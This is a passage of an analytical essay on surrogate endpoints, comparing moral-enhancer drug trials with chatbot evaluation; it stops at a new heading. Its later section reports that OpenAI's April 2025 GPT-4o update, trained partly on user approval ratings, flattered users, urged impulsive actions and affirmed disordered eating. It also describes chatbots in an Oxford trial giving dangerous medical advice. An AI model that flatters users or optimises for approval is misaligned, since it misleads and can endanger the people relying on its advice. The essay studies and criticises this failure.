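Even a utilitarian should hesitate to use the dilemmas as a score. Terbeck and Francis cite evidence that people with antisocial traits are more willing to push the man, so a high score can come from indifference to harming someone instead of concern for the greater number. People's answers also vary with the wording. In one study, participants were more likely to accept the act when the question was phrased in terms of saving people rather than killing them.

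Answers to written moral dilemmas do not reliably predict what people would do. In work by Terbeck and Francis's group, most people who read the footbridge dilemma said they would not push the man, but most who acted it out in virtual reality pushed him. Some other virtual experiments have found that actions match written answers, and nobody knows whether written answers or virtual actions are closer to how people would act on a real bridge. A drug trial that used only written dilemmas might therefore measure something quite different from conduct.

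### Does behaviour change when implicit scores change?

The evidence on this question is much better for implicit tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 randomised studies with 87,418 participants. Some experimenters showed people pictures of admired black people, while others asked them to imagine another person's point of view or told them to try to avoid bias. The studies covered many topics besides race, including alcohol, dieting and self-esteem, and *Experimentally Induced Changes in Implicit Measures Do Not Influence Behavior. Why?* (Lai, 2018) lists moral identity among them.

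Few studies compared the same two procedures, so the analysts used a network meta-analysis. This method can estimate how procedure A compares with procedure B when some studies compare A with doing nothing and others compare B with doing nothing.

Several procedures changed implicit scores slightly. Giving people a goal of showing less bias lowered scores by 0.29 standard deviations, and directly weakening an association, for instance with the pictures of admired black people, lowered them by 0.23. These figures may be too high, because small studies reported larger effects than precise ones, a common sign that failures went unpublished.

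Behaviour changed less. Of the 571 groups of participants, 94 had also completed a behavioural task. Procedures that directly weakened an association reduced biased behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.20). The largest effect on behaviour came from procedures that made people feel threatened, for example by telling them they would have to give a speech to a panel of judges. These procedures increased biased behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations (0.14 to 0.64) but hardly changed implicit scores.

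For the 63 groups where this was possible, the analysts also estimated how much of each procedure's effect on behaviour came through the change in implicit scores. The estimates were all close to zero, none was statistically significant, and they barely varied between studies.

### How close this comes to a trial-level test

Forscher and colleagues compared many randomised attempts to change implicit scores and asked whether behaviour changed too, which comes close to testing for a trial-level association between the two. Researchers have no comparable body of evidence on whether drugs that raise trust-game scores improve later conduct.

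However, a full trial-level test would plot each experiment's effect on behaviour against its effect on the score. In their main calculation, Forscher and colleagues instead estimated how far the score accounted for the effect on behaviour within each experiment, then averaged the results. This partly relies on comparing people who received the same procedure but ended up with different scores. Those people were not randomly assigned to their scores, so the comparison has the same weakness as comparing heart patients whose extra beats disappeared with those whose extra beats continued.

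Implicit scores were also only weakly correlated with behaviour (0.09 across the studies that reported it), so a causal effect would have been hard to detect. Even if the association were entirely causal, lowering the score by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.23 × 0.09). A single trial would need nearly 40,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. The meta-analysis therefore can't rule out a small causal effect, but it provides no evidence that changing the score would change behaviour much.

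There is also little evidence here about long-term treatment, and almost none about drugs. Only 3% of the groups went through a procedure with more than one session, and none of the twelve categories of procedure was for drugs. In 82% of the groups, every participant was a university student. Many of the behavioural tasks were themselves substitutes for conduct. Researchers measured how far a participant sat from a black person, for example, or asked people how much they intended to drink or whether they would join a hypothetical drinking game.

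### What defenders of implicit tests reply

Defenders point out that implicit scores predict some behaviour. A 2009 meta-analysis that Forscher and colleagues cite found that implicit tests predicted behaviour better than questionnaires on socially sensitive subjects, where people may hide their views. Later reviews disputed how general this advantage is. Scores predicted behaviour best when people's implicit and stated attitudes agreed.

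They can also argue that many experiments measured the wrong behaviour. Most theories behind the tests hold that automatic associations guide people mainly when they are hurried, distracted or not trying to control themselves, so a considered answer on a questionnaire about future plans would be a poor test. Forscher and colleagues found that impulsive behaviour changed more than other behaviour. But implicit scores changed no more in those studies, and the researchers had too little information to estimate whether the scores explained the difference.

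Another reply is that the tests are too noisy to reveal a real effect. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critic's article, reports that when several hundred people retook such tests within a few days, their two scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.30. Random error this large weakens any correlation with behaviour. Correcting for a reliability of 0.3 would raise the predicted change in behaviour from 0.02 standard deviations to about 0.07. That is still small, although small biases could add up for someone subject to thousands of such decisions.

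Some interventions may also do better than the average. *Evaluative conditioning interventions*, a meta-analysis with 23,845 participants, examined procedures that repeatedly pair an object with something pleasant or unpleasant, such as a snack with a picture of disease. It reports a small overall effect on attitudes and behaviour combined. This suggests that repeated training can have some effect, but because the figure combines the two outcomes, it can't show that behaviour changed because attitudes did.

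These are good reasons not to dismiss implicit tests. But a correlation between people's scores and their behaviour is an individual-level association, and before CAST cardiologists had a much stronger one between extra heartbeats and death. To justify judging propranolol by an implicit test, researchers would need evidence that treatments that lower the score also improve behaviour, and the largest search for such evidence found none.

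### Neither drug is a moral counterpart of encainide or flecainide

The heart drugs reliably suppressed extra beats, and CAST then showed that they increased deaths. Oxytocin and propranolol have not been shown to improve laboratory moral scores reliably, and no comparable trial has shown that they worsen moral behaviour outside the laboratory. Oxytocin does not reliably raise trust in people in general, and the main evidence that propranolol lowers implicit bias is an experiment with 36 volunteers.

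No trial has followed people who took oxytocin or propranolol to see whether they later did serious harm to others, so it would be wrong to cite either drug as a moral enhancer that improved a score and made people worse. The lack of such reports is not evidence of safety either, because encainide and flecainide had no proven excess of deaths before the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

Experiments of the usual size would have been too small to find such harm even with a longer follow-up. Suppose a drug caused one user in a hundred to commit a serious wrong, such as an assault or a large fraud, within a year. If oxytocin had this effect and the 29 investors who received it in Zurich had taken it daily for a year, there would have been about a 75% chance that it caused none of them to commit such an act.

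## What surrogate rules would require of a moral enhancer trial

Investigators have to decide which behaviour counts as better, and how to observe it, before they can test whether a drug that raises a laboratory moral score also improves behaviour.

*The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) examines the most ambitious answer, a "moralometer" that would measure how good a person is overall compared with other people. Sun and Schwitzgebel set four conditions for it. There must be general facts about who is morally better than whom. The measure must pick out the right characteristics and weigh them correctly, and its scores must mean the same thing across people, groups and times. They think it unlikely that any measure would satisfy most theorists on all four.

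If researchers asked people to rate someone's morality from 0 to 100, each judge would apply a different standard. Suppose Abigail is kinder and fairer than Chien-Ho, while he is purer and more respectful of authority. A judge who cares only about kindness and fairness will rank Abigail higher, but one who counts all four virtues may rank Chien-Ho higher. If researchers instead fixed the list of virtues and their weights in advance, every participant would face the same standard, but it would be the researchers' own and could miss what an act means in context. For example, a gift of $10 is a bigger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. There is also no agreed way to weigh one virtue against another, so nobody can say exactly how a stingy but fair person compares with a generous one who plays favourites. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that people's morality can often be compared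 roughly, but not precisely.

A drug trial can avoid part of this problem. Cardiologists have no measure of overall health either, so they count deaths, strokes and heart attacks. A moral enhancer trial could likewise count one kind of conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as assault, and compare two groups without ranking anybody. Passing such a trial would show only that the drug reduces assaults, not that it makes people good.

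### Harm, reputation and records

The harm a person does to others is closest to what people want a moral enhancer to change, but investigators can rarely observe it. Victims may not know who cheated them, may be too frightened to say, or may live far away. A count of harms also leaves out the good people do and the help they fail to give. The count depends partly on luck too, since two people may drive home drunk and only one of them kill a pedestrian.

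People who live or work with a participant see conduct that never reaches a court, including small kindnesses and daily cruelty. But they see only one side of the participant's life, and they may share his faults. Sun and Schwitzgebel point out that Adolf Eichmann seems to have thought highly of his fellow Nazis' character. A trial could partly correct for this by asking several people from different parts of a participant's life, including some outside his social group, without telling them whether he is taking the drug.

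Official records of convictions or disciplinary offences are much easier to collect, and investigators can get them even for participants who drop out. But they leave out every wrong that is legal or undetected, and they reflect the decisions of police and prison officers as well as participants' conduct. Randomisation keeps the comparison fair as long as the drug doesn't affect detection. If the police detect one assault in five, they should detect about the same share in both arms of a trial. But a drug that made people plan more carefully could help them avoid detection, which would reduce convictions without reducing crime.

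No single measure is good enough alone, but records have one great advantage, which is that investigators have already used them in randomised trials.

### Prison trials of vitamins and fish oil

Gesch, Hammond and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of supplementary vitamins, minerals and essential fatty acids*, gave 231 young adult prisoners in Britain daily nutritional supplements or matching placebos for an average of about 142 days. They counted disciplinary offences that the prison had proved beyond reasonable doubt. Prisoners who received the supplements committed 26.3% fewer offences than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 44.3%). Among prisoners who took the capsules for at least two weeks, offences fell by about 35% on the supplements, from 16 to 10.4 per thousand days, and by 6.7% on placebo.

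Dutch investigators tried a similar supplement in 221 prisoners aged 18 to 25, for one to three months. *Effects of nutritional supplements on aggression, rule-breaking, and psychopathology* (Zaalberg and colleagues, 2010) reports a significantly lower rate of recorded incidents on the supplement, about 40% below the placebo rate. A later review, *Multinutrients for the Treatment of Psychiatric Symptoms in Clinical Samples*, attributes part of that gap to a rise in incidents in the placebo group. Neither staff ratings of aggression nor prisoners' reports of their own psychiatric symptoms improved significantly, so Zaalberg and colleagues advised caution.

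If the Dutch investigators had judged the supplement by questionnaires alone, they would have concluded that it did nothing. That may have been the same kind of mistake investigators nearly made with interferon, which prevented infections without changing the laboratory test result. The British trial can't confirm the pattern, because Gesch and colleagues published the prisoners' questionnaire scores only from the start.

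The opposite pattern has also occurred. *A systematic review of the effect of dietary and nutritional interventions* (Poulter, Coe and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of omega-3 fatty acids in Singapore, led by Adrian Raine. After three months, prisoners on omega-3 rated their own antisocial behaviour 0.56 standard deviations lower than prisoners on placebo did, a fairly large effect, but officers' reports of rule-breaking showed no difference. The prisoners may have behaved better in ways officers didn't see, or they may only have described themselves more favourably, and a regulator with only the questionnaire could not tell which.

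The evidence that supplements improve prisoners' conduct has weakened since 2010. Poulter and colleagues found six supplement studies that counted rule violations. They report a significant improvement in three studies in their abstract and four in their text, but two of the more recent studies found none. Meyer, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of omega-3 long chain polyunsaturated fatty acids on aggressive behavior*, then reported a 16-week trial in 314 Australian prisoners. Scores for observed aggression fell from 0.58 to 0.22 on omega-3 and from 0.68 to 0.15 on placebo, so omega-3 showed no benefit. This result should carry little weight until a full report appears, because it comes from a conference abstract that the organisers list as withdrawn without stating a reason.

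Conduct in prison is itself a surrogate if the aim is to protect people outside. Raine, Choy and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-3 and vitamin D supplementation to reduce recidivism*, noted that three randomised trials had given omega-3 to prisoners, but none had examined whether the prisoners reoffended after release.

### ReINVEST, a trial that counted convictions

The largest trial of this kind tested sertraline, a common antidepressant that makes more serotonin available in the brain. Low levels of a serotonin by-product are associated with aggression and impulsiveness, so researchers hoped the drug would reduce impulsive violence. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier trials of the idea were small and used laboratory measures or self-reported aggression as proxies for real conduct.

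The results of a pilot study without a control group had looked excellent. *Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders* reports that 34 men with violent convictions started sertraline and 20 completed three months. Impulsivity fell by 35%, anger by 63% and assault by 51%. Every man who finished asked to stay on the drug.

Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025) then ran a randomised trial in New South Wales, reported in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*. They recruited men with at least two violent convictions and a high score on an impulsiveness questionnaire. All the men took sertraline for four weeks. The investigators then randomly assigned 630 of them to continue or to switch to a placebo, without telling them which, and used state court records to see who was convicted of a new violent offence committed within a year.

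The drug made no difference to that outcome. Of the men on sertraline, 72 of 319 (22.6%) committed such an offence, compared with 70 of 311 (22.5%) on placebo, a relative risk of 1.00 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.34).

The men's questionnaire scores improved greatly, and about equally in both groups. By week 22, impulsiveness had fallen by 17.7 points on sertraline and 18.9 on placebo, from a typical starting score of 85. Anger and irritability fell by 25.1 and 25.4 points, from about 72. Without a control group, these improvements would have been credited to the drug, as they were in the pilot. Some of the fall was probably regression to the mean, because the investigators admitted only men who scored high on the day of screening, and people picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average next time. Fewer than half of the men supplied scores at week 22, and those who stayed may have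 been doing better than those who left.

| Trial | Recorded conduct | Questionnaires and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gesch and colleagues, vitamins, minerals and fatty acids | 26% fewer offences | Published only for the start |
| Zaalberg and colleagues, similar supplement | About 40% fewer incidents | No significant improvement |
| Singapore trial, omega-3 | No difference | Less self-reported antisocial behaviour |
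| Butler and colleagues, sertraline | No difference | Improved equally on drug and placebo |

ReINVEST does not rule out that sertraline reduces violence. Only 58% of the men were still taking their tablets regularly at week 10, and about a quarter at the end of the year, which would hide part of any real effect. Both groups also had weekly calls, a crisis line and regular contact with nurses and psychologists. Butler and colleagues suggest that this support reduced offending in both groups, which left less offending for the drug to prevent.

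Akpanekpo and colleagues looked for evidence of that by comparing the placebo group with men who had begun the four-week run-in but were never randomised. After adjustment for known differences, the placebo group committed about 0.19 fewer violent offences per man over a year. But most of the men in the comparison group had lost touch or lost interest, and such men may be more likely to offend anyway. Cardiologists made a similar comparison between patients who responded to a heart drug and patients who didn't.

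The results for domestic violence were more hopeful. In the first year, 19.1% of men on sertraline and 24.8% on placebo committed a domestic violence offence, a category that includes breaches of protective orders and damage to property. That difference could be due to chance. Over two years the figures were 28.2% and 35.7% (relative risk 0.79, interval 0.63 to 0.99), but the investigators chose the two-year comparison after the trial had ended, so the result is a good reason to run another trial but too weak to justify prescribing the drug.

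### Do economic games predict conduct?

Prison trials can use court and disciplinary records because the participants offend often. For ordinary volunteers, researchers usually fall back on economic games such as the trust game, so it matters whether people who are generous in a game are generous elsewhere.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, tested this by observing the same people in several games and in situations outside the games where they could be more or less generous. They also asked the participants about their past behaviour. The games "do a poor job explaining" either the behaviour observed outside them or the past behaviour participants reported.

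This makes games a worse starting point than extra heartbeats were. Cardiologists knew that patients with frequent extra beats died more often, whereas how people play games is only weakly linked to how they behave outside them. The link may look weak partly because a single chance to help someone is a noisy measure of character, and repeated observations would probably agree better with the games. A drug could also change generosity both in games and in life even though games are bad at telling generous people from mean ones. For instance, players might differ mainly in how they understand the rules, while the drug shifts everyone's generosity. Only trials that measure generosity in both settings could show this.

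### How many people a trial would need

For a score, the number of people needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. For an event that happens to a proportion p₁ of people without the drug and p₂ with it, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

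| What the trial measures | Effect | People in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory moral score | Gain of 0.3 standard deviations | about 175 |
| Violent reconviction within a year | 20% reduced to 15% | about 900 |
| Rare serious offence within a year | 1% reduced to 0.75% | about 21,800 |

The last two rows both assume a drug that prevents a quarter of offences. The trial in the last row has to be 24 times as large as the one above it only because the offence is rarer. The 1% rate is closer to what a trial of a drug for the general public would find, since most people will never commit a serious crime.

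Real trials would need to be larger still. If the courts recorded only one in five of the violent offences in the second row, the trial would compare 4% with 3% and need about 5,300 people per arm. If instead half the participants stopped taking the drug at the start, the measured effect would halve, to a fall from 20% to 17.5%, and the trial would need about 3,800 people per arm.

When planning ReINVEST, Butler and colleagues expected 33% of the placebo group to reoffend violently and hoped that sertraline would cut this to 21%, which required 230 men in each arm. They recruited more than that, but the placebo rate was 22.5%. At that rate, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the drug cuts reoffending to about 14%. The confidence interval just includes a 25% reduction, the same effect as in the table. Recruitment took almost eight years and stopped when the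 money ran out. At that pace, recruiting 1,800 men would take 22 years.

A developer who can choose between 175 people for an afternoon and 900 for a year will naturally prefer the laboratory score.

### Applying the regulator's demands

Drug regulators approve treatments for diseases and have no established route for approving a drug meant to improve the conduct of healthy people. Their rules for surrogate endpoints can still be applied to such a drug by analogy.

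A sponsor would first have to state a context of use, including which score would stand in for which conduct. "Reduces violent reoffending in impulsive men with two violent convictions, judged by a particular impulsiveness score" would be acceptable if there were evidence for the score, but "improves morality" would be too vague. Evidence from one group may be of little use for another. In the withdrawn Australian trial, 71% of the prisoners who would have stayed long enough to take part were ineligible because they showed too little aggression, and the general public is less aggressive than prisoners are.

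The statement would also have to specify the dose. In an American prison trial that Poulter and colleagues describe, a low-dose multivitamin reduced serious rule violations by 39% compared with placebo. Prisoners on a higher dose committed 48% more violations than those on placebo, a difference just short of statistical significance. The increase may be due to chance, but epoetin also helped patients at modest doses and harmed them at higher ones.

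The statement should also include anything given alongside the drug. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, by Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, describes the most realistic moral enhancers as aids to a person's own effort, such as psychedelic drugs taken as part of moral learning, an AI that questions its user's reasoning, or virtual reality that builds empathy. The paper treats their effectiveness as an open question. A trial of a psychedelic combined with skilled teaching would not show what the drug does when people take it without the teaching, such as at a party.

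Trial-level evidence is the hardest requirement to meet. A sponsor would need randomised trials that measured both the laboratory score and later conduct. The treatments should be as varied as those tested for LDL cholesterol, and could include drugs, talking therapies and training programmes.

Hardly any such trials exist. ReINVEST measured both scores and violent convictions, but sertraline affected neither, so the trial can't show whether the two move together. Few others are on the way. National Elf Service's *Mentalisation-based therapy for anti-social personality disorder shows promise in rare prison-based trial* cites a review of 14,000 applications to British research ethics committees. Only 100 planned to involve people in prison or on probation, and three of those tested a treatment. The cheapest way to get more evidence would be to add games and questionnaires to rehabilitation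 trials that already follow participants through court records. Until researchers have done this many times, no laboratory moral score can meet even the "reasonably likely" standard for accelerated approval.

The search for off-target harm would have to cover people who never joined the trial. A safety report like ReINVEST's, which lists serious adverse events in 6.9% of men on sertraline and 9.3% on placebo, would not be enough. Investigators would also need outcomes for partners, colleagues and outsiders, and for several kinds of wrongdoing, because a drug that reduced assaults might increase fraud.

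Investigators should also count harm from the first dose onward. In ReINVEST, as in CAST, everyone took the active drug during a run-in before randomisation. Of the 166 men who began ReINVEST's run-in but were not randomised, 11 left because of adverse events and 12 for reasons related to an offence. There was no placebo group in those weeks, so it is unclear whether sertraline contributed to these departures. ReINVEST had an independent safety board but, unlike CAST, no formal stopping rules.

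If a regulator did allow provisional use, a confirmatory trial should already be enrolling, with conduct fixed beforehand as its main outcome. The domestic violence result from ReINVEST is a good candidate for such a trial. Confirming the first-year difference would take about 820 men in each arm, over two and a half times as many as ReINVEST had. Follow-up would have to run beyond the first year, because courts took a median of 157 days to finish a case after a violent offence. Investigators would also have to keep participants on treatment. In ReINVEST, men who received text-message reminders were 53% more likely to complete the trial or stay meaningfully involved.

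Withdrawing approval would be difficult to enforce. Sertraline, propranolol and fish oil are sold for other purposes, so a regulator could forbid a company to advertise them as moral enhancers but could not remove them from the market. Bevacizumab likewise stayed on sale for other uses after it lost its approval for breast cancer. Users might also be bad judges of when to stop. Someone whose drug has dulled his concern for outsiders may not notice or mind, whereas a patient feels the pain when a painkiller fails. The regulator should therefore set the conditions for withdrawal at the start, including a deadline for the confirmatory trial's results.

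### If people disagree about what is moral

One objection is that nobody can test a moral enhancer when people disagree about what moral improvement is. Gordon and colleagues list this among the standard criticisms of moral enhancement. Campaigners for and against abortion, for example, may each act on their principles and consider the other side's conduct seriously wrong, and no trial could settle which of them a drug had improved.

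People agree about much else, though. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite a study in which students at two American universities rated how relevant various traits are to morality. The two groups gave almost identical ratings, with compassion, honesty and fairness near the top. Students at two universities in one country are a narrow sample, but few people anywhere defend unprovoked assault or fraud against the poor. A regulator could approve enhancers only for reducing conduct of this sort, and not for contested cases.

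A drug could still score well in a trial by making men docile. Prison records include refusals to follow instructions as well as violence, and docility would reduce both. Whether docility is a moral improvement depends on who is giving the instructions. In the British nutrition trial, serious incidents, including violent ones, fell by 37% among men who took the supplements for at least two weeks, and minor ones by 33%, so greater obedience alone is not an obvious explanation. Any trial that counts rule-breaking should report violence and refusals to follow instructions separately.

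People would still disagree about how to weigh one outcome against another, for example if a drug prevented ten assaults but caused three frauds. Doctors who prescribe darbepoetin face a similar problem, because they have to weigh avoided transfusions against strokes. But a kidney patient who accepts the risk of a stroke bears it himself, while the risk of fraud would fall on people who had no say in whether the drug was taken.

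### If there is no time to wait

If Persson and Savulescu are right that a malicious few could use new technology to cause a catastrophe, waiting twenty years for conduct trials also carries a risk. AIDS activists made a similar argument to the FDA, with good reason.

Persson and Savulescu would hold back drugs that improve thinking until safe and effective moral enhancement is available. The philosopher John Harris objects that people would die in the meantime of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that the delay would slow the development of moral enhancement, which needs scientific advances too. They propose giving cognitive enhancers first to researchers who work on moral enhancement, and later to members of the public who agree to be morally enhanced as well. Even this proposal, which is meant to avoid delay,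 would start the public stage only once moral enhancement is known to be safe and effective, and a laboratory score can't establish that.

The comparison with AIDS also fails because patients who demanded AZT were likely to die without it, and they took the risk themselves. Most users of a moral enhancer would be healthy, and much of the risk would fall on other people. If ten million people took a drug that raised the yearly rate of serious wrongdoing from 1% to 1.25%, an additional 25,000 of them would do serious wrong each year. A trial would need about 28,000 people in each arm to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that increase, so a study of a few hundred volunteers would not detect it.

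Laboratory scores are especially poor evidence that a moral enhancer would prevent the deliberate release of a pathogen, the catastrophe that makes the matter urgent. Anyone planning such an attack is unlikely to volunteer for a trial or to take the drug afterwards, and a higher average score among students is almost no evidence of how the drug would affect that person.

Urgency is a good reason to start large trials that measure conduct now, but it does not make a weak surrogate more accurate. It could also justify provisional use of an enhancer in a group with a high rate of violence and few alternatives, where a confirmatory trial can be fairly small.

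### If the effects fall on groups

Investigators who randomise individuals assume that treating one person does not change the outcome for another. This assumption is reasonable in a cholesterol trial but doubtful in a trial of conduct, since most wrongs involve at least two people. Gesch and colleagues thought the prisoners who took supplements might have calmed the whole prison. The placebo group would then have behaved better too, and the trial would have underestimated the benefit.

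The error can also go the other way. Imagine a prison wing where 50 men take a drug and 50 take a placebo. Without the drug, each group would commit 12 offences a month. The drug makes men submissive, and the men on placebo take advantage of them. Offences fall to 10 a month in the treated group and rise to 14 in the placebo group. The investigators report that the drug reduces offending by 29%, but the wing still has 24 offences a month.

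The remedy is to randomise whole wings, prisons or schools and to count every offence in each. This costs a great deal of statistical power, because people in the same place resemble each other. The required number of participants rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people in each unit and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between units. With wings of 100 men and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3, so the trial that needed 900 people in each arm now needs about 2,700, or 27 wings. That is expensive but feasible for a large prison system.

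A trial of this kind could detect whether a drug moves harm from treated men to their neighbours. It would also detect some of the hostility to outsiders that critics fear from drugs like oxytocin, if investigators recorded conflicts between prison wings as well as within them. It could not measure the effects that matter most to Persson and Savulescu, because nobody can randomly assign countries to a drug and wait to see which go to war. Anyone who recommended moral enhancement as a protection against war would therefore be using conduct in prisons or towns as a surrogate for the conduct of states, with no trial to validate that surrogate.

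## Chatbots that scored well and served users badly

Chatbot companies can observe their users far more easily than investigators can follow prisoners after release. In April 2025, hundreds of millions of people used OpenAI's ChatGPT every week, and the company could learn within days how they liked a new version. But a rating is only a surrogate for the quality of the advice, since users usually give it before they act on the reply.

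### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT. GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that learns to write replies from huge amounts of text. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model's replies may appeal to quirks in the people who rate them, and so seem to improve when they have not.

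Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late in training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give in ChatGPT. It also included changes that involved newer data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

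OpenAI then tested the combined model. It generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also looked good in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company tracked their ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and use of the chatbot. The safety tests mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. No test required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

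OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

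According to OpenAI, the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

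### What the ratings missed

The surrogate was users' approval, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by preferences in the A/B test. The true endpoint was whether acting on the chatbot's replies served users well. The model harmed some people by encouraging them in beliefs and plans that were bad for them.

OpenAI's A/B test resembled a randomised drug trial, but its endpoint was a surrogate. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested it partly on users' approval, so the test showed little about whether the model served users well. Similarly, a cardiologist who chose a drug because it suppressed extra heartbeats, and then tested it by counting extra heartbeats, would have learned little about its effect on deaths.

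Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose that users rate 100,000 conversations, and that in 500 of these the user proposes something dangerous. The old version of the chatbot endorses the plan in 10 of the 500, and the new version endorses it in 100. Even if all 90 additional users gave a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up, approval would fall by only 0.09 percentage points, and a one-point rise in the other conversations would more than offset that. Many of the 90 would probably be pleased to hear that their plan was good, so the harmful replies could even raise the score. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, gives a figure of 500 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, at the same rates, the new version would endorse an extra 450,000 dangerous plans weekly.

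Of the two chatbot cases, this one is closer to the heart drugs, because improving the measure probably caused the harm. Agreement pleases users and also confirms their mistakes, just as blocking sodium channels probably both suppressed extra beats and made the remaining ones more dangerous. It also resembles the epoetin case. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the ratings were useful in moderation. OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

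The evidence is much weaker than in the drug cases. CAST had a placebo group and a count of deaths, while the case against the GPT-4o update consists of examples and OpenAI's own judgement. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had made several changes to the model at once. Its account includes no count of people harmed and no comparison between models trained with and without the new thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

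Harm from a chatbot can be easier to see than harm from a drug. A doctor whose heart patient died could not tell whether the drug was responsible, but anyone who reads a reply praising starvation can see that it is bad. Expert testers therefore had a chance of noticing the problem before launch, and some partly did. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics are good.

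Its first statement also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better surrogate than an immediate thumbs-up, because some users will have had time to discover that the advice was bad. But a user the chatbot persuaded to leave a good job or distrust a friend may still be satisfied months later.

### The Oxford trial of medical chatbots

OpenAI never measured whether users were better off. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford came closer in a randomised trial of chatbots as medical advisers, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The university's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of its kind.

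heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* describes the design. The investigators recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they liked, which for most people meant a search engine.

Participants received scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had agreed unanimously on the right answers. In one scenario, which VentureBeat describes, a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out, and it hurts him to look down. The scenario also includes distracting details, such as the exams he has just finished. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and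 should go to hospital at once.

The investigators also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a participant in between:

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47.0% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot named a relevant condition less often (34.5%) than people without one (47.0%), and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the difference was statistically significant. VentureBeat's statement that the control group was 76% more likely to name a relevant condition probably refers to odds, since 47.0% is about 36% higher than 34.5%. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient's safety than naming the condition.

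Tested on their own, the models also did less well than the 94.9% suggests. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives separate figures for each model. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions (99.2%) but the worst at recommending an action (48.8%). GPT-4o named fewer conditions (94.7%) but recommended the right action more often (64.7%). A hospital that chose one of these models by its diagnostic score would have picked the one that gave the worst advice about what to do next.

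### Where the diagnoses were lost

Performance dropped in two steps of similar size between the models working alone and the participants using them. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. The participants' final answers included one at most 34.5% of the time.

Some of the first loss occurred because people left out details. A participant whose scenario described gallstones told Command R+ about severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway meal, but not where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two participants given the scenario of a bleed around the brain told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly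 advised urgent care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

The missing word may have been "suddenly". Doctors treat a headache that starts suddenly as a warning sign of bleeding, and a doctor who heard about a terrible headache and a stiff neck would ask how quickly the pain began.

The second loss came after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation. Participants included about 1.3 of these in their final answers, and only about a third of those were correct. They had little basis for choosing, because the models gave good and bad suggestions together in equally confident prose.

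### Did exams and simulated patients predict the result?

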